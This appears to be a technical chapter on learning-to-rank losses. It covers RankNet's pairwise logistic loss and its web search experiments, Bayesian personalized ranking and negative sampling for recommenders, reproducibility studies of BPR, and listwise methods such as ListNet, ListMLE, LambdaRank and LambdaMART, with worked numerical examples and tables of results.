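| Pair | Score difference | Predicted probability | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
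| A over C | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

A gets a total upward push of 0.731 + 0.269 = 1.000. B gets 0.119 upwards and 0.731 downwards, for a total of −0.612, and C's total is −0.388. The three totals add up to zero because each pair pushes its two items by equal amounts in opposite directions.

The saving grows with the number of pairs. The earlier example of a query with 2 excellent, 3 good and 5 poor documents has 31 pairs, so the original method needs 62 backward passes and the new one needs 10. The program still calculates a push for every pair, but this takes very little time compared with running the network.

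On 1,000 web queries, the change made training 5.1 times faster for a one-layer network and 8.0 times faster for a two-layer network. In a test on artificial data with up to 512,000 documents per query, doubling the number of documents multiplied the original training time by about 3.8 and the new time by about 2.3. Updating the weights less often did not explain the speedup, since the original method took nearly the same time when it updated them once per query. The totals for each document became the starting point for LambdaRank.

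### Which target probabilities fit together

Anyone who uses targets other than 1 has to consider how they fit together. If a should rank above b with probability 0.6, the score difference must be ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If b should also rank above c with probability 0.6, b's lead over c is 0.405 as well. The lead of a over c is then 0.811, which corresponds to a probability of 0.692. In general, if the two inner probabilities are p and q, the outer one must be

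pq / (1 + 2pq − p − q).

With p = q = 0.6, this is 0.36/0.52 = 0.692.

No set of scores can produce 0.6 for both inner pairs and 0.5 for the outer one. Training on those targets still converges, but to predictions of about 0.53 for each inner pair and 0.57 for the outer pair.

Burges and colleagues proved that the target probabilities for neighboring items in an order determine those for all other pairs. When each item is favored over the next, the target probability rises with the distance between two items. For example, if each of ten documents beats the next with probability 0.6, the first must beat the last with probability 0.975.

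These probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, from which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the loss for reward models. Burges and his co-authors mention the connection but call the assumption of underlying Bradley-Terry probabilities "overly restrictive" for their needs. Their example is a ranking in which A is certain to beat both B and C, and B is certain to beat C. In the Bradley-Terry model, A can be certain to beat B only if B's worth is zero. But B needs a positive worth to beat C, so the model cannot represent this ranking exactly.

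The objection matters less in practice, because finite RankNet scores cannot produce a probability of exactly 1 either. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of 0.993 for the neighboring pairs and 0.99995 for the outer pair. Training can move these probabilities closer to 1 by widening the gaps between scores.

RankNet's training pairs need not be consistent with each other. Burges notes in his overview that RankNet can even train on preferences that form a cycle. If the only training data is a cycle of three documents, the loss is lowest when all three have the same score.

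Near-certain preferences also make the size of a score difference hard to estimate. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the score difference from 4.6 to 6.9, so a small error in the measured probability causes a large error in the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore recommends comparing items whose rewards are fairly close. Errors in the size of the difference matter less for a search engine, which needs only the order of its results.

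### Training on ties

RankNet can learn from pairs of documents with the same grade by setting their target to 0.5. The loss is then lowest when d = 0 and rises equally in both directions, so training pulls the two scores together.

Burges and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They generated vectors of 50 random numbers, graded them on six levels using a random polynomial, and trained a network with and without the tied pairs. The table shows the share of test pairs that the network put in the right order.

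| Training vectors | Pairs without ties | Correct | Pairs with ties | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,060 | 59.5% | 2,450 | 59.6% |
| 500 | 10,282 | 67.0% | 12,250 | 66.9% |
| 1,000 | 20,452 | 68.1% | 24,500 | 68.2% |
| 5,000 | 101,858 | 69.0% | 122,500 | 68.8% |

The ties made almost no difference, but they were only about a sixth of the pairs, and search data can contain many more. The tied items in this data also had similar values. When assessors give two web pages the same grade, one page may still be clearly better, as with the passages about iron-rich foods, and a target of 0.5 would train the network to score the two pages equally.

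### What a badly misordered pair costs

The Ranking SVM, RankBoost and RankNet each minimize a function of the score difference, summed over preference pairs. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* writes the Ranking SVM and RankNet losses in this form, and RankBoost's exponential loss also fits it. The three functions behave similarly on correctly ordered pairs but very differently on pairs whose scores are far apart in the wrong order.

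| Score difference | Hinge (Ranking SVM) | Exponential (RankBoost) | Logistic (RankNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 2 | 2.72 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 4 | 20.1 | 3.05 |
| −6 | 7 | 403 | 6.00 |

Once a pair is badly misordered, each further point of score difference adds about 1 to the hinge and logistic losses but multiplies the exponential loss by about 2.7.

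The choice of loss matters when some labels are wrong. Suppose a model has correctly learned to score one kind of document 3 points above another, and an assessor then labels one such pair the wrong way round, giving it a score difference of −3. Under the exponential loss, the gradient has magnitude 20.1 for the mislabeled pair and 0.05 for a correctly labeled one, so it takes about 400 correct pairs to balance one mistake. Under the logistic loss, the magnitudes are 0.953 and 0.047, so about 20 correct pairs are enough. Under the hinge loss, correct pairs have no gradient at a difference of 3, so the mislabeled pair can shrink the difference to 1, below which the gradients of the correct pairs oppose it.

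Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, makes the same point about classification. The weight on a mislabeled example can grow without limit under AdaBoost's exponential loss, but cannot exceed 1 under the logistic loss. He adds that this makes the logistic loss more robust, though still vulnerable to label noise. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio had proved in 2008 that random label noise can cause any boosting method with a convex loss to fail. On the classification problem they constructed, flipping a tenth of the labels severely damaged boosting with either loss.

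Hastie (2009) explains in *Boosting and Additive Trees* that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the exponential and logistic losses lead to the same probabilities, so the choice between them would not matter. If nine of ten judges prefer a, the logistic loss is lowest at a score difference of d = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and the exponential loss at half that, 1.1. The hinge loss is lowest at d = 1 whether nine or six of the ten prefer a, so its score differences indicate which item should win but not how often.

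In a small experiment by Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reported in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, the hinge and logistic losses were about equally sensitive to random label errors. They trained networks on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to give the larger digit a higher score, and flipped some of the labels at random. The table shows how often the networks ordered new pairs correctly. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(d)), never exceeds 1, however strongly the scores contradict a pair's label.

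| Labels flipped | Hinge | Logistic | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 57.6% | 58.3% | 68.8% |

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for RankNet. The networks trained for 100 rounds on a small dataset, long enough to memorize the flipped labels, whereas Burges and colleagues kept the version that did best on separate queries. The differences were also smaller when Nishimori and colleagues trained a language model on preferences between chatbot responses. Flipping 40 percent of the labels lowered its win rate against reference responses from 84.5 to 79.6 percent with the logistic loss, and from 85.8 to 82.1 percent with the sigmoid loss.

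The gradient of a bounded loss almost disappears for badly misordered pairs, so training may leave a correctly labeled pair in the wrong order if the model has not learned it yet. The sigmoid loss is also not convex, so training can get stuck at a poor solution even when the model is a weighted sum of features.

### The web search experiment

Burges and colleagues tested RankNet on their search-engine data, with its 569 features. They used 11,336 of the 17,004 queries for training, 2,834 for choosing the best version of each model and 2,834 for the final test. Assessors had graded some documents from 1 to 5, and the researchers gave the rest a 0. Because some documents graded 1 were still quite relevant, the researchers added a random sample of ungraded documents to the training data as clearer examples of bad results. The resulting training set had 384,314 documents and 3,464,289 preference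 pairs.

"Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent" compares two versions of RankNet with four other systems. The one-layer version computes a weighted sum of the features, and the two-layer version has ten hidden units, which let it learn nonlinear combinations of them. PRank learns a weighted sum and a set of thresholds between grades from one document at a time. Quadratic PRank adds the products of features, for 162,734 features in total. OAP-BPM averages many PRank models. RankProp alternates between fitting a target number for each document and adjusting those numbers to reflect the current ranking. The table gives NDCG at rank 15 on the test queries, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

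| System | NDCG@15 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic PRank | 0.327 ± 0.011 | 39 h 52 min |
| Linear PRank | 0.412 ± 0.010 | 11 min |
| OAP-BPM | 0.454 ± 0.011 | 10 h 23 min |
| RankProp | 0.460 ± 0.011 | 23 min |
| RankNet, one layer | 0.477 ± 0.010 | 1 h 7 min |
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 ± 0.010 | 5 h 51 min |

The two-layer network clearly beat all four alternatives. The fairest test of the loss compares the one-layer RankNet with RankProp, which also used a single layer. The one-layer RankNet led by 0.017, but the intervals overlap slightly, so the evidence for the loss is weaker than the paper suggests when it says the results "clearly" demonstrate its benefit.

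The difference between the two RankNets was not statistically significant either. The one-layer network scored 0.479 on its training queries, almost the same as on the test, so more data would probably not have helped it. The two-layer network scored 0.500 in training and 0.488 on the test, so it had more room to improve with more data. In one test on artificial data, a hidden layer made no difference with 500 training vectors, but with 12,500 it raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 90 to 98 percent.

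All the scores are low partly because assessors had graded only about 1 percent of the test documents, or roughly ten of the more than 950 documents per query. An excellent page that nobody had graded counted as worthless and pushed graded pages down the list. This affected every system, but not necessarily equally, because the grades came from earlier comparisons of top-ranked documents and may have favored systems similar to the search engines in those comparisons.

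The baselines did not include RankBoost or the Ranking SVM, although the paper discusses both. All four baselines learned from individual documents, so the experiment offers some support for training on pairs but doesn't show that the logistic loss is better than the hinge or exponential loss. *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models* (2020) reports a later comparison on a public Microsoft dataset, where RankBoost reached an NDCG of 0.33 and RankNet only 0.20. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.229 on the same data, so this particular RankNet was probably badly trained. The 2020 paper was about explaining rankings, which didn't require getting the best performance from each method.

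### RankNet in use

Microsoft adopted RankNet quickly. *MSN Search and Learning to Rank*, a blog post from June 2005, quotes the search engine's general manager, Ken Moss, announcing a "brand new ranker" based on a neural network. In *RankNet*, a Microsoft retrospective published a decade later, Burges recalls that the previous system took several days to train on a cluster of computers, while RankNet took a couple of hours on one machine. He considers training speed the main technical lesson of the project, because it let the team run more experiments and use more data.

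Burges also credits RankNet's better results to the flexibility of neural networks, since the previous system could learn only weighted sums. The 2005 experiment supports this only weakly, because the hidden layer added just 0.011 to NDCG. Burges criticizes the pairwise objective for giving too little weight to the first few results.

The loss is now common beyond the original network. Lightning IR, a software library for training neural search models, includes it under the name RankNet. In quantum chemistry, *Learning to Rank for Selected Configuration Interaction* (2026) uses the same formula to rank determinants, the building blocks of an approximate quantum state, by how much each contributes.

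## Bayesian personalized ranking for purchases and views

Recommender systems apply RankNet's logistic loss to data that contain no judgments. An online shop records which products each customer bought or viewed, but not which ones they rejected. If Anna hasn't bought a certain lamp, she may dislike it or may never have seen it.

A common approach is to label each item 1 if the customer has bought it and 0 otherwise, then train a model to predict the labels. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR*, first presented in 2009, that every item the shop might newly recommend is then labeled 0. A model flexible enough to fit the labels perfectly would score all of these items 0 and could not rank them. Their alternative, Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR), trains on preference pairs.

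### The assumption and where it fails

BPR assumes that a user prefers every item they have bought or viewed (an observed item) to every item they haven't. If a shop sells products A to E and Anna has bought A and B, her purchases give six pairs, with A and B each preferred to C, D and E. None of these pairs compares C, D and E with each other, although these are the products the shop has to rank for her. The model has to infer their order from other customers' purchases.

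BPR's assumption that customers prefer the items they chose to those they didn't is weakest for items they never saw. A product that the shop never displayed counts as less preferred, just as position bias makes low search results look rejected, so training tends to repeat the shop's earlier choices about what to display. BPR also treats not buying a bestseller the same as not buying an obscure product, although the first is stronger evidence of a customer's taste because most customers have probably noticed the bestseller. A bestseller is also the preferred item in a very large number of pairs, which raises its score.

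Items the customer already owns get high scores because they are the preferred item in all their training pairs. That is useful for recommending coffee but not washing machines, so evaluators often remove past purchases from the ranked list.

### From a prior to a loss

Let Θ be the model's trainable parameters, and let d be user u's score for an observed item i minus the score for an unobserved item j. BPR models the probability that u prefers i to j as 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), as RankNet does for a pair of documents. If users and pairs are independent, the likelihood of the data given Θ is the product of these probabilities over all triples (u, i, j).

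The method is Bayesian because it adds a prior, an assumption about Θ before seeing any data. The prior is a normal distribution centered on zero, with variance v for each parameter. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Θ given the data is proportional to

(product over triples of 1 / (1 + exp(−d))) × exp(−‖Θ‖² / 2v),

where ‖Θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign shows that the most probable Θ minimizes

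sum over triples of ln(1 + exp(−d)) + λ‖Θ‖², with λ = 1/(2v).

The sum is the logistic pairwise loss, and the other term penalizes large parameters. If a purchased item scores 1.2 and an unobserved one scores 0.4, then d = 0.8, the probability is 0.690 and the loss is 0.371.

The independence assumption is unrealistic because many pairs share the same purchase. In practice, researchers choose λ by trying several values, as Rendle and colleagues did, rather than by deriving it from a belief about the parameters.

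The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a standard measure that counts correctly ordered pairs instead of summing their losses. For one user, AUC is the share of pairs of one observed and one unobserved item in which the observed item scores higher. This equals 1 minus the pairwise error.

### Sampling and one gradient step

One of the datasets in the BPR paper has 426,612 purchases and 4,000 products, which make about 1.7 billion triples. Calculating the gradient over all of them for every update would take too long. Going through the data one user at a time is also slow, because many updates in a row involve the same purchase. BPR instead updates the parameters using one randomly drawn triple at a time. It usually converges after a number of updates proportional to the number of purchases, long before it has used every triple.

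The most common scoring function for BPR is matrix factorization, which needs no product descriptions. It learns a short vector for each user and each item, and the score is the inner product of the two vectors. If Anna's vector is (1, 0.5), the purchased item's is (1, 0.4) and the unobserved item's is (0.1, 0.6), the scores are 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, as above.

The size of the update is 1 − 0.690 = 0.310 times the learning rate, here 0.1, which gives 0.031. Anna's vector moves by 0.031 times the difference between the two item vectors (purchased minus unobserved). The purchased item's vector moves by 0.031 times Anna's, and the unobserved item's moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

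| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0.5) | (1.028, 0.494) |
| Purchased item | (1, 0.4) | (1.031, 0.416) |
| Unobserved item | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.069, 0.584) |

The score difference rises from 0.8 to 0.905, and the loss falls from 0.371 to 0.340. The purchased item's score also rises for customers whose vectors point in a similar direction to Anna's, so one person's purchases affect another's recommendations.

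The example leaves out the penalty, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The update rule printed in the BPR paper has the wrong sign for this term and would make the parameters grow. Lerche and Jannach (2014) give the correct sign in *Using Graded Implicit Feedback for Bayesian Personalized Ranking*.

### The Rossmann and Netflix experiments

Rendle and colleagues tested BPR on purchases by 10,000 customers of the online shop Rossmann and on a sample of Netflix data with 10,000 users, 5,000 films and 565,738 ratings. They discarded the Netflix star ratings, so the task was to predict which films a person would rate, not which they would like. They removed one random item from each user's history, trained on the rest and measured AUC, which here is the share of the user's never-chosen items that the model ranked below the removed one.

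The BPR paper used the method to train matrix factorization and a nearest-neighbor model, which scores an item by its learned similarity to the user's past choices. The baselines were two other ways of training matrix factorization, a nearest-neighbor model with a fixed similarity formula, and a list of the most popular items. Both BPR models beat all the baselines on both datasets. One of the baselines, weighted matrix factorization, minimizes squared error on the 0 and 1 labels. On Netflix, BPR matrix factorization with 8 numbers per vector did about as well as this baseline with 128.

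The researchers also calculated an upper limit on the AUC of any method that shows everyone the same list. On Netflix this limit was 0.8801, so popularity alone can explain much of a high AUC. The personalized methods, including the simple nearest-neighbor model, exceeded it.

Measuring performance by AUC favored BPR because BPR's loss is a smooth version of AUC. Like pairwise error, AUC gives no extra weight to the top of the list.

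### Which items to compare

Drawing unobserved items uniformly becomes inefficient as the model improves, because most products in a large catalogue are obviously wrong for a given customer. At a score difference of 5, the strength of the update is only 0.007, compared with 0.310 in the example.

Several methods look for harder comparisons:

- Popularity sampling draws items in proportion to how often people choose them.
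- Adaptive sampling, which Rendle and Freudenthaler introduced in 2014, favors unobserved items that the current model ranks highly for that user.
- Dynamic negative sampling, which *Diversity-Augmented Negative Sampling for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* (2025) describes, draws a few items uniformly and keeps the one with the highest score.
- WARP draws items until one scores above the observed item or less than 1 point below it. If that takes 40 draws from 4,000 products, roughly 100 products score that high. WARP gives the update more weight when this number is large.

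These sampling methods change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns, since drawing an item twice as often has the same effect as doubling its weight in the loss. Uniform sampling optimizes AUC, while sampling highly ranked items puts more emphasis on the top of the list. However, the highest-scoring unobserved items are also the ones the customer is most likely to want, so sampling them more often risks producing more false preferences.

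Sampling harder negatives also takes more computation. If the choice of items depends on the user, a graphics processor can't reuse the same unobserved items for many users at once. *Improved Estimation of Ranks for Learning Item Recommenders with Negative Sampling* (2024) therefore keeps uniform sampling and corrects the ranks it estimates from the sample.

Lerche and Jannach added comparisons between items the user had already interacted with. Ordinary BPR cannot rank a product viewed three times against one viewed once. Their version can rank such items by the number of interactions or by how recent the last one was. These pairs are much rarer than ordinary pairs, so Lerche and Jannach sampled them 75 percent of the time.

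On data from the fashion retailer Zalando, they measured the share of the top ten recommendations that the customer later bought. Using recency raised this share from 5.4 to 7.1 percent, but using the number of interactions lowered it to 4.3 percent. The researchers suggest that counts may favor products the customer had lost interest in. If so, more detailed feedback helps only when it reflects what the customer wants now.

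### Comparing with many items at once

Sampled softmax loss compares each observed item with several unobserved ones in a single step. In its simplest form, the loss is

−ln [exp(s(i)) / (exp(s(i)) + sum over sampled items j of exp(s(j)))],

where s(i) is the observed item's score. With one sampled item, this is the BPR loss. With more, the highest-scoring ones get most of the push. If the observed item scores 1.2 and three others score 1.0, 0.4 and −2, the downward pushes are 0.355, 0.195 and 0.018. The loss therefore concentrates on hard comparisons without a special search for them. Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, warns that a small sample usually leads to a different solution from the full softmax, which includes every item, however long training lasts.

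*On the Effectiveness of Sampled Softmax Loss for Item Recommendation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares these losses on four datasets, using matrix factorization and LightGCN, a model that also combines the vectors of users and items connected by past choices. The table gives NDCG for the top 20 recommendations.

| Model and loss | Gowalla | Yelp | Amazon books | Alibaba fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
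| Matrix factorization, BPR | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.048 |
| Matrix factorization, sampled softmax | 0.088 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Matrix factorization, full softmax | 0.143 | 0.058 | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| LightGCN, BPR | 0.155 | 0.052 | 0.032 | 0.051 |
| LightGCN, sampled softmax | 0.157 | 0.061 | 0.046 | 0.060 |
| LightGCN, full softmax | 0.143 | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.056 |

Sampled softmax beat BPR on every dataset with LightGCN but on only one with matrix factorization. The researchers attribute the difference to vector length, which their sampled version ignores because it scores items by the angle between vectors. LightGCN adjusts the lengths by other means, but matrix factorization cannot. The full softmax results support this explanation because they show that matrix factorization does benefit from comparisons with many items.

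Sampled softmax also reduced popularity bias, because the unobserved items came from other users' choices and so were often popular. Wu and colleagues divided the items into ten groups by popularity, each with the same number of interactions. When they trained LightGCN with BPR, the most popular group contained less than 1 percent of the items but accounted for over 35 percent of the successful recommendations. With sampled softmax on the Amazon data, the ten groups contributed almost equally.

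### How well BPR replicates

Researchers often use BPR as a baseline for new recommendation methods, and it often performs worse than they do. *Revisiting BPR* (Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues, 2024) found that the result can depend on which implementation researchers use. Of the third-party libraries examined, only Elliot had all the features of the original. Many used a single regularization penalty for users and items, while the original has separate penalties for users, observed items and unobserved items.

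The researchers tuned BPR in four libraries and wrote their own version with adaptive sampling. The table compares the NDCG of these implementations for the top 100 recommendations with that of a list of the most popular items, a neural network called Mult-VAE and a linear model called EASE. The last two columns show results on interactions that happened after those used in training.

| Method | MovieLens | Million Song | MovieLens, by date | Yelp, by date |
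|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.191 | 0.058 | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| BPR, RecBole | 0.179 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| BPR, LightFM | 0.184 | 0.058 | 0.104 | 0.003 |
| BPR, Implicit | 0.288 | 0.257 | 0.132 | 0.035 |
| BPR, Cornac | 0.369 | 0.311 | 0.166 | 0.057 |
| BPR, researchers' version | 0.401 | 0.329 | 0.173 | 0.061 |
| Mult-VAE | 0.416 | 0.297 | 0.172 | 0.047 |
| EASE | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.170 | 0.053 |

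Someone who used RecBole's version of BPR as the baseline would conclude that the method is worse than showing everyone the same list. The researchers' own version beat every other method on Yelp. On the Million Song data, it beat Mult-VAE but remained well behind EASE. On MovieLens split by date, its lead over Mult-VAE and EASE was not statistically significant.

Adaptive sampling accounted for part of the improvement. It raised the score of the researchers' version from 0.388 to 0.401 on MovieLens and from 0.313 to 0.329 on Million Song, and cut the number of passes through the MovieLens data from 350 to 85. Separate penalties scored higher than a shared one on MovieLens (0.388 versus 0.367) but lower on Million Song (0.280 versus 0.312).

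Milogradskii and colleagues suspect that RecBole and LightFM did badly because they use the optimizers Adam and Adagrad, which adapt each step to earlier gradients. Uniform sampling produces many tiny gradients, which may make these optimizers respond less to an informative pair. But their own version reached 0.382 on MovieLens with Adam and uniform sampling, so the choice of optimizer doesn't explain most of RecBole's deficit.

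The results of Milogradskii and colleagues also cast some doubt on the comparisons in which BPR did worse than sampled softmax. They found that BPR often does poorly with Adam's default settings, and they chose vectors of 1,024 numbers. Wu and colleagues used Adam at its default learning rate and vectors of 64 numbers for every loss function. These shared settings may have suited BPR less well than sampled softmax.

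Careful tuning has also helped competing methods. *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (2021), which Rendle co-wrote, retuned iALS, a weighted matrix factorization method that the 2009 experiments had compared with BPR. On four benchmarks, tuned iALS beat the published results of every other method on at least half of the measures. In *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022), BPR scored at most a third as high as iALS on one dataset but slightly higher on another.

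In *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (2025), weighted matrix factorization still beat BPR on all three recommendation datasets. On MovieLens, its NDCG for the top ten was 0.280, against 0.212 for BPR. Sampled softmax beat BPR on MovieLens and on data from the games store Steam, and was almost level with it on electronics. Even so, *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) calls BPR the standard objective for training on implicit feedback.

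RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, has had a reproducibility track since 2020. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, count 51 papers in the track up to 2025, including *Revisiting BPR*. They find that these papers mostly rely on the same few datasets and measures as the rest of the field.

Reproducing a published number doesn't show that the original researchers tuned the model properly. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reran the experiments behind HuggingBench, a recommendation benchmark, and matched LightGCN's published scores to four decimal places. But the software had used the default learning rate in every run instead of the listed alternatives. LightGCN is normally trained with the BPR loss, and *Fast Matrix Factorization for Online Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* (2017) had already found that BPR's final accuracy depends on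 the learning rate.

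## Choosing between pointwise, pairwise and listwise training

BPR and sampled softmax learn from the same purchases, but their losses compare different numbers of items at a time. Liu (2009) uses this difference to classify ranking methods in *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*. A pointwise loss depends on one item and its label, a pairwise loss on two items for the same query, and a listwise loss on all of a query's items together. All three can train the same kind of model, a function that scores one item at a time, so they differ in training but not necessarily in use.

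### One item at a time

The simplest pointwise method is regression, which minimizes the squared difference between each document's score and its grade. Suppose three documents have grades 3, 2 and 1. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 put them in the right order but have a squared error of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Scores of 2, 2.1 and 1 reverse the first two documents but have an error of only 1.01. Regression therefore uses part of the model's capacity on differences that don't affect the ranking.

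PRank, one of RankNet's baselines, learns thresholds between grades instead of assuming fixed distances. For each document, it checks which thresholds the score is on the wrong side of. Suppose the thresholds between four grades are 0, 1 and 2, and a document with the top grade scores 0.4. The score should be above all three thresholds but is below two of them. PRank lowers each of those two by 1 and adds the document's feature vector to the weights twice, which raises the document's score.

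One argument for PRank was that it learns from m documents instead of up to m² pairs. Burges and colleagues replied that pairing documents only within a query and skipping ties leaves far fewer pairs, and that the feature vectors took up most of their system's memory anyway.

McRank treats relevance grades as classes. It uses decision trees to estimate the probability of each grade for a document, then sorts the documents by expected grade.

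### The whole list at once

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, objected that pairwise training ignores the fact that ranking is a prediction about a list. Their method, ListNet, turns the grades and the scores into two probability distributions over possible orders and minimizes the cross-entropy between them. Ten documents have 3,628,800 possible orders, so in practice ListNet uses only the probability that each document comes first. For a document i with grade y(i) and score s(i), the loss is

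−sum over i of T(i) × ln S(i),

where T(i) = exp(y(i)) / sum over j of exp(y(j)) and S(i) = exp(s(i)) / sum over j of exp(s(j)).

In the RankNet example, three documents should rank A, B, C but score 1, 2 and 0. If their grades are 2, 1 and 0, the target probabilities T are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while the scores give 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. ListNet pushes A up by 0.42 and B down by 0.42, and leaves C unchanged because its probability already matches the target. RankNet also pushes C down, widening gaps that are already in the right direction.

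With two documents, dividing the top and bottom of S(1) by exp(s(1)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = s(1) − s(2). This is RankNet's predicted probability, so ListNet's loss becomes RankNet's cross-entropy, with T(1) as the target probability t. If document 1 is preferred and gets all the target probability, t = 1 and the loss is the logistic pairwise loss.

ListNet's own targets are softer. For grades one step apart, t is 0.731 and the loss is lowest at d = 1. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, criticize this because the loss can penalize a confident correct order more than a wrong one. Here the loss is 1.35 for a correct order at d = 5 but only 0.84 for a wrong order at d = −0.5.

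The listwise method ListMLE maximizes the probability of a correct order. Its probability model fills the list from the top, choosing each document from those that remain with probability proportional to exp(score). If the correct order is A, B, C and their scores are 1, 2 and 0, the probability of that order is 0.245 × 0.881 = 0.216, and the loss is −ln 0.216 = 1.53. With two documents, the ListMLE loss is the logistic pairwise loss.

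ListMLE needs a complete order, but graded documents often tie. Xia and his co-authors prove that, under certain conditions, it leads to the best ranking with unlimited data, but they count any imperfect ranking as simply wrong, so one swap at the bottom of the list is as bad as a complete reversal.

### When fewer pairwise errors make a worse page

In Burges's example, a page of 16 results, two of them relevant, gets worse as its pairwise errors fall from thirteen to eleven. The table shows the change in NDCG, with a gain of 1 for each relevant result.

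| Ranks of the relevant results | Pairwise errors | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 15 | 0 + 13 = 13 | 1 + 0.250 = 1.250 | 0.766 |
| 4 and 10 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 0.431 + 0.289 = 0.720 | 0.441 |
| 1 and 2 (ideal) | 0 | 1 + 0.631 = 1.631 | 1 |

The 2006 paper by Burges and colleagues that introduced LambdaRank gives a more extreme case. If the two relevant documents are first and last among 1,000, the ranking has 998 pairwise errors. Moving them to second and third leaves only two errors, but a user who reads only the first result now finds nothing relevant.

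### LambdaRank's weights

LambdaRank keeps RankNet's pairs but multiplies the push on each one by the change in NDCG that would result from swapping the two documents. If documents i and j have grades l(i) and l(j) and ranks r(i) and r(j), that change is

|2^l(i) − 2^l(j)| × |1/log2(1 + r(i)) − 1/log2(1 + r(j))| / (largest possible DCG).

At each training step, LambdaRank scores and sorts a query's documents, calculates a weight for each pair, and adds up the weighted gradients for each document. These weights change as the ranking changes, unlike the fixed grade-based weights that Cao, Xu and colleagues gave the Ranking SVM.

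On the page with relevant results at ranks 1 and 15, swapping the lower one with the result at rank 2 would change NDCG by 0.234, while swapping it with the result at rank 14 would change it by only 0.004. Suppose each result scores 0.1 less than the one above it. RankNet's total upward push is then 4.6 for the relevant result at rank 1 and 9.1 for the one at rank 15, so most of the push goes to raising the lower result. With LambdaRank's weights, the totals are 1.75 and 0.61, and most of the push goes to keeping the upper result in place.

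Burges and his co-authors chose this rule by testing ten on validation data from a web search engine and keeping the best, not by deriving it from a theory. On 10,000 test queries from the same engine, LambdaRank beat RankNet, and LambdaRank's weighted sum did about as well as RankNet's two-layer network when NDCG covered more of the top ten results. On a company's internal search data, with only 400 queries, the differences were not statistically significant.

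Since LambdaRank specifies a gradient directly, it is not obvious which loss it minimizes, if any. While the ranking stays fixed, the loss is RankNet's with a weight on each pair, but these pair weights jump whenever two documents swap places. Yue and Burges (2007) studied the question empirically in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures*. As Burges explains, they shift a trained model's weights slightly in random directions and check whether NDCG on the training queries falls every time. If it falls in all 459 directions tried, one can be 99 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of directions would improve it. Burges reports that LambdaRank reaches such an optimum, but it is only a local one, so a distant set of weights could still be better.

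### LambdaMART's trees

LambdaMART uses the same pushes to train boosted decision trees. It builds the model one tree at a time, and a document's score is the sum of the trees' outputs. For each new tree, the program

1. scores and sorts every query's documents with the trees built so far;
2. calculates each document's total push;
3. fits a tree that groups documents with similar pushes, splitting on features such as the number of matching words;
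4. gives each leaf a value, and adds a fraction of it to the score of every document that lands there.

Newton's method sets a leaf's value to the sum of the pushes in the leaf divided by the sum of their curvatures, which measure how quickly the pushes would shrink as the scores change. If a leaf holds two documents with pushes of 0.30 and −0.10 and curvatures of 0.08 and 0.12, its value is 0.20/0.20 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, both scores rise by 0.1, even though the second document's push is downward.

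LambdaRank updates its network after each query, whereas LambdaMART uses all the queries to choose each split in its trees. LambdaMART can therefore choose a split that worsens the rankings for some queries if it improves the others more. It can also start from an existing model's scores and add trees that correct them.

Boosted trees also explain why McRank, a pointwise method, outperformed LambdaRank, which used neural networks. The result had seemed to favour pointwise training, but experiments with LambdaMART showed that McRank's advantage came from its trees rather than its loss.

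### What LambdaRank optimizes

In *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) treat the ranking as a hidden variable and describe LambdaRank as alternating between two steps. The first sorts the documents by their current scores. The second holds those ranks fixed and lowers the logistic loss, weighting each pair by how much swapping its two documents would change NDCG.

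LambdaRank minimizes a loose upper bound on lost NDCG. Its weighted loss is an upper bound, apart from terms that don't depend on the scores while the ranks are fixed, on a cost that is itself at least as large as the lost NDCG. Suppose a query has a single relevant document, at rank 4. The lost NDCG is 1 − 0.431 = 0.569. The cost adds up the gains from swapping the document with each of the three above it, which gives 0.569 + 0.200 + 0.069 = 0.839. If the document is at rank 10, the lost NDCG is 0.711 but the cost is 1.65.

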